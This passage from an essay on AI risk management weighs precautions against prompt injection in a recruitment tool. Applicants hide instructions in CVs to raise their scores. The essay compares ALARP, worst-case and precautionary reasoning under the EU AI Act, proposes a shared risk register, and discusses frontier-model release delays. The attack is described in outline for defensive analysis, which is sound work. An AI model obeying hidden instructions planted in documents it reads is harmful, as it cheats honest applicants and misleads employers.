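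After applicants adapt, the best option in the example also exceeds the 37% ceiling. It costs €5,000, while the employer's expected loss is 60 × €200 = €12,000 a year, which puts the ceiling at about €4,400. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending reduces the probability of a breach smoothly, but this provider has only three options, and their effects depend on how applicants react.

### As low as reasonably practicable

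Many safety regulators use a stricter rule, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Teichmann describes three levels of risk. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are so small that they need little attention. Developers must reduce the risks in between until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a precaution is still necessary if it costs slightly more than it saves.

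For the recruitment tool, the design change costs about €3,000 more a year than the filter with human review. With current methods, it prevents 6 more unfair gains, at a cost of about €510 each. To justify stopping at the filter, a provider would have to argue that €510 is grossly disproportionate to one honest person's chance of a job, which would be hard.

Negligence law in English-speaking countries uses a similar test. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list its four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. As an example of the last factor, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless. Courts rarely put numbers on these factors and mostly look for an obvious disproportion between them.

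The main objection to ALARP is that "reasonably" gives companies an excuse to save money. In 2010 the European Commission tried to prevent this for medical devices by objecting to an international standard that allowed cost to influence how far manufacturers reduced risks. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of cost. The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risks. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

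So the strict wording may only have hidden the role of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same problem with the first draft of the AI Act, which also used "as far as possible". They were sceptical of treating the "state of the art" as the point at which to stop reducing risk, because in practice it seems to mean whatever good companies currently do. For example, a weak filter in a recruitment tool would meet that standard if every other recruitment tool had one too.

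The final Article 9 is a compromise. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it requires measures that are "appropriate and targeted". But it requires providers to reduce those risks through design "as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost, and it leaves out the Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Teichmann interprets the result as ALARP, which is plausible, especially as Article 9 also calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. Still, a provider would take a legal risk by rejecting a feasible design change only because of its price.

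A risk may still be too high after a company has reduced it as far as reasonably possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore recommend separately checking whether the system's benefits justify the remaining risk.

### Planning for the worst plausible attacker

Both of these rules depend on estimates of how often attacks will succeed, and attackers can make those estimates wrong by changing tactics. Security engineers often avoid the problem by choosing the precaution that does best against the strongest attacker they consider plausible, without estimating how probable that attacker is. There is good reason to do this when a defence has to last for years, because attackers will probably improve in that time.

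For the recruitment tool, the worst plausible attacker might be a company that sells rewritten CVs. Suppose its service becomes popular and 2,000 applicants try to cheat instead of 200. The adapted attack would leave 360 unfair gains with the filter. With the design change, it would leave 150 if the same share of applicants switch to visible wording. The design change is better whether 200 or 2,000 applicants try to cheat, so the provider doesn't have to know which is more likely.

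The provider has to decide which attacks are too implausible to prepare for. A foreign intelligence service could bribe one of its engineers, but preparing for this would leave the provider less money to help the 200 qualified applicants whom the tool rejects by accident each year. One way to judge plausibility is to compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's potential gain. An applicant might pay €50 for a better chance of an interview, but is unlikely to pay €50,000. However, even an expensive attack becomes plausible if one expert can sell it to a thousand people.

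### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle, as Teichmann describes it, is that people should avoid an action that may severely harm the public, even if scientists aren't certain that it will. Teichmann sees the AI Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring by governments, as applications of this principle. The principle makes most sense for harms that nobody can undo, such as the theft of 20,000 CVs, because a provider that delays a product to prevent them can still release it later.

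The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions create risks too, so a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. People think it gives them guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. Honest applicants, for example, may lose interviews with the filter or without it, and withdrawing the tool would return every decision to recruiters, who have prejudices and get tired. A rule against any possible harm to honest applicants would therefore forbid all three options.

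The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that people have to specify which precaution is justified, given how serious the harm is and how strong the evidence for it is. They must then reject any version of the principle that would also forbid the precaution it recommends. The rule "avoid anything that might deprive an honest applicant of an interview" fails this test because it forbids both using the filter and leaving it out. The rule "avoid any design in which one successful attack exposes every stored CV" passes because it would lead the provider to store the CVs separately from the model, which doesn't threaten anyone with a comparable harm.

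Steel's reply seems to successfully defend the precautionary principle when the harm is severe and the precautions are fairly harmless. Even Sunstein accepts a narrower version for catastrophes. The principle is much less useful for deciding how to handle hidden instructions, because both the attack and the defence could deprive an honest person of an interview.

### The choice for the recruitment tool

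The provider should give the model only the visible text. This option ranks first under Article 9's order of preference, under ALARP, and against the worst plausible attacker. It also ranks first in the cost calculation if an applicant's interview is given at least a fairly small value. Automatic rejection ranks first only if the employer ignores applicants' losses and assumes that attackers won't adapt.

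If the new software takes three months to build, the filter with human review is a reasonable substitute until then. Afterwards the provider can keep the filter running without letting it affect scores, and use the number of flagged CVs to see how many applicants are trying to cheat. The provider should also warn employers that visible wording can still raise a score. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the knowledge and training it can expect employers to have, so a technical note about prompt injection wouldn't be enough for most recruiters.

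Whether 15 unfair gains a year are acceptable depends on the limit the provider set beforehand. If the limit was 20, the tool passes, but it would fail if the CV-rewriting service appeared and the number rose to 150. The provider still shouldn't ignore the 15 after a pass, but it would probably help more people by working next on the tool's wrongful rejection of 200 qualified applicants.

### One register and one owner

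The security team and the people responsible for accuracy can make such comparisons only if they list their risks in the same place. A shared register could have entries like these, which are invented:

| Risk | Possible causes | Precaution | New risk from the precaution | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that recruiters can't see changes a score | Hidden instructions, or leftovers from a file converter | The software reads text from a picture of the page | It misreads faint print | The provider changes the software |
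| Visible wording raises a score unfairly | A purchased CV, or an innocent turn of phrase | The provider looks for phrases that recur in many CVs | Honest applicants who used the same template come under suspicion | The supplier updates the model, or a new phrase appears in 30 CVs |
| Qualified applicants get low scores | Model error, or tampering with training data | Recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications | More people see private data | The employer starts hiring for a new kind of job |

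The fourth column is easy to neglect. Suppose the provider had chosen a cheaper version of the design change, in which the software deletes invisible text from the file instead of reading a picture of the page. Programs that scan paper CVs often store the recognised words in an invisible layer over the image. The software would delete those words, and the model would receive an empty CV. Testers would miss this problem if they tried only CVs with hidden instructions.

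Precautions can also interfere with each other. If the software removes hidden text before the filter runs, the filter will find nothing, and the provider may conclude that applicants have stopped cheating. The filter therefore has to run first. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the measures for different requirements may interact. Such conflicts are much easier to spot when both teams use the same register.

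One person should be responsible for deciding whether the total remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise the security manager can accept one part and the accuracy manager another, without anyone accepting the total. The person responsible needs the authority to stop a release and preferably shouldn't earn a bonus for sales. When the two managers disagree, that person decides and writes down why.

The owner of a risk can share the work with other organisations. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or much more than the others involved. The model's supplier is in the best position to retrain the model, the provider to test the whole tool, and the employer to check how its recruiters use the scores. But the owner at the provider still has to consider what happens if the supplier or the employer doesn't do its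 part.

Triggers for retesting work best if the owner chooses them before release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad sign. Some triggers should be events outside the provider's control, such as a sudden doubling in flagged CVs, a complaint from a rejected applicant, or a post on a careers forum about a new trick.

### Delay as a precaution

A provider can also release its tool later or not at all. Barrett and colleagues recommend a formal decision on whether to go ahead before each major stage of development or deployment. They also quote NIST's advice to stop safely when a risk is unacceptable and not resume until the developer can manage it. Teichmann similarly reads the AI Act to mean that a provider shouldn't deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its risk acceptable.

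Delay has its own victims, though. Suppose the provider postpones the recruitment tool for three months, during which 5,000 people apply, 1,000 of them qualified. This prevents the 15 unfair gains that would otherwise occur in that time. But if recruiters working without the tool wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants instead of 5%, 30 more qualified people lose an interview. If the recruiters reject only 4%, the delay protects both groups. The provider can't tell which is true unless it tests the old process as well. (These figures are invented too.)

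Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, face the same decision on a larger scale. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

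Many headlines were about a different delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that the company also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, to make staffing and technical changes. Holding back a finished model keeps it from outsiders who might misuse it, but someone could still steal it, and it could still cause damage inside the company. Postponing the training delays those risks too.

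Like Anthropic, OpenAI has done this. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing AI development but thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero", but thinks the right choices can make them very small. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it, and asks for a much better safety case. The objection is reasonable, because pointing out that some risk always remains doesn't show that the remaining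 risk is acceptable.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is finished. The company also released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Evaluators from METR and two other organisations now work inside Anthropic and could in principle check such claims, but according to TheZvi, AI companies haven't given evaluators the full access implied by the promise of "employee-like" access.

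A developer could answer part of this criticism by publishing the condition that will end the delay, though it may not know the right condition yet. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and that acting too early can obstruct progress while acting too late can mean tolerating high risks. He recommends that companies adopt preliminary rules and keep improving them, as they do with their products. Critics could then check how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually resolves the questions it left open.

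The provider of the recruitment tool could do this in one sentence, for example by stating that it will release the tool once an adaptive attacker succeeds in at most 2 of 50 test rounds and the tool rejects no more qualified applicants than recruiters do. If both limits turn out to be badly chosen, the provider can change them, but it should publish the old ones next to the new ones.
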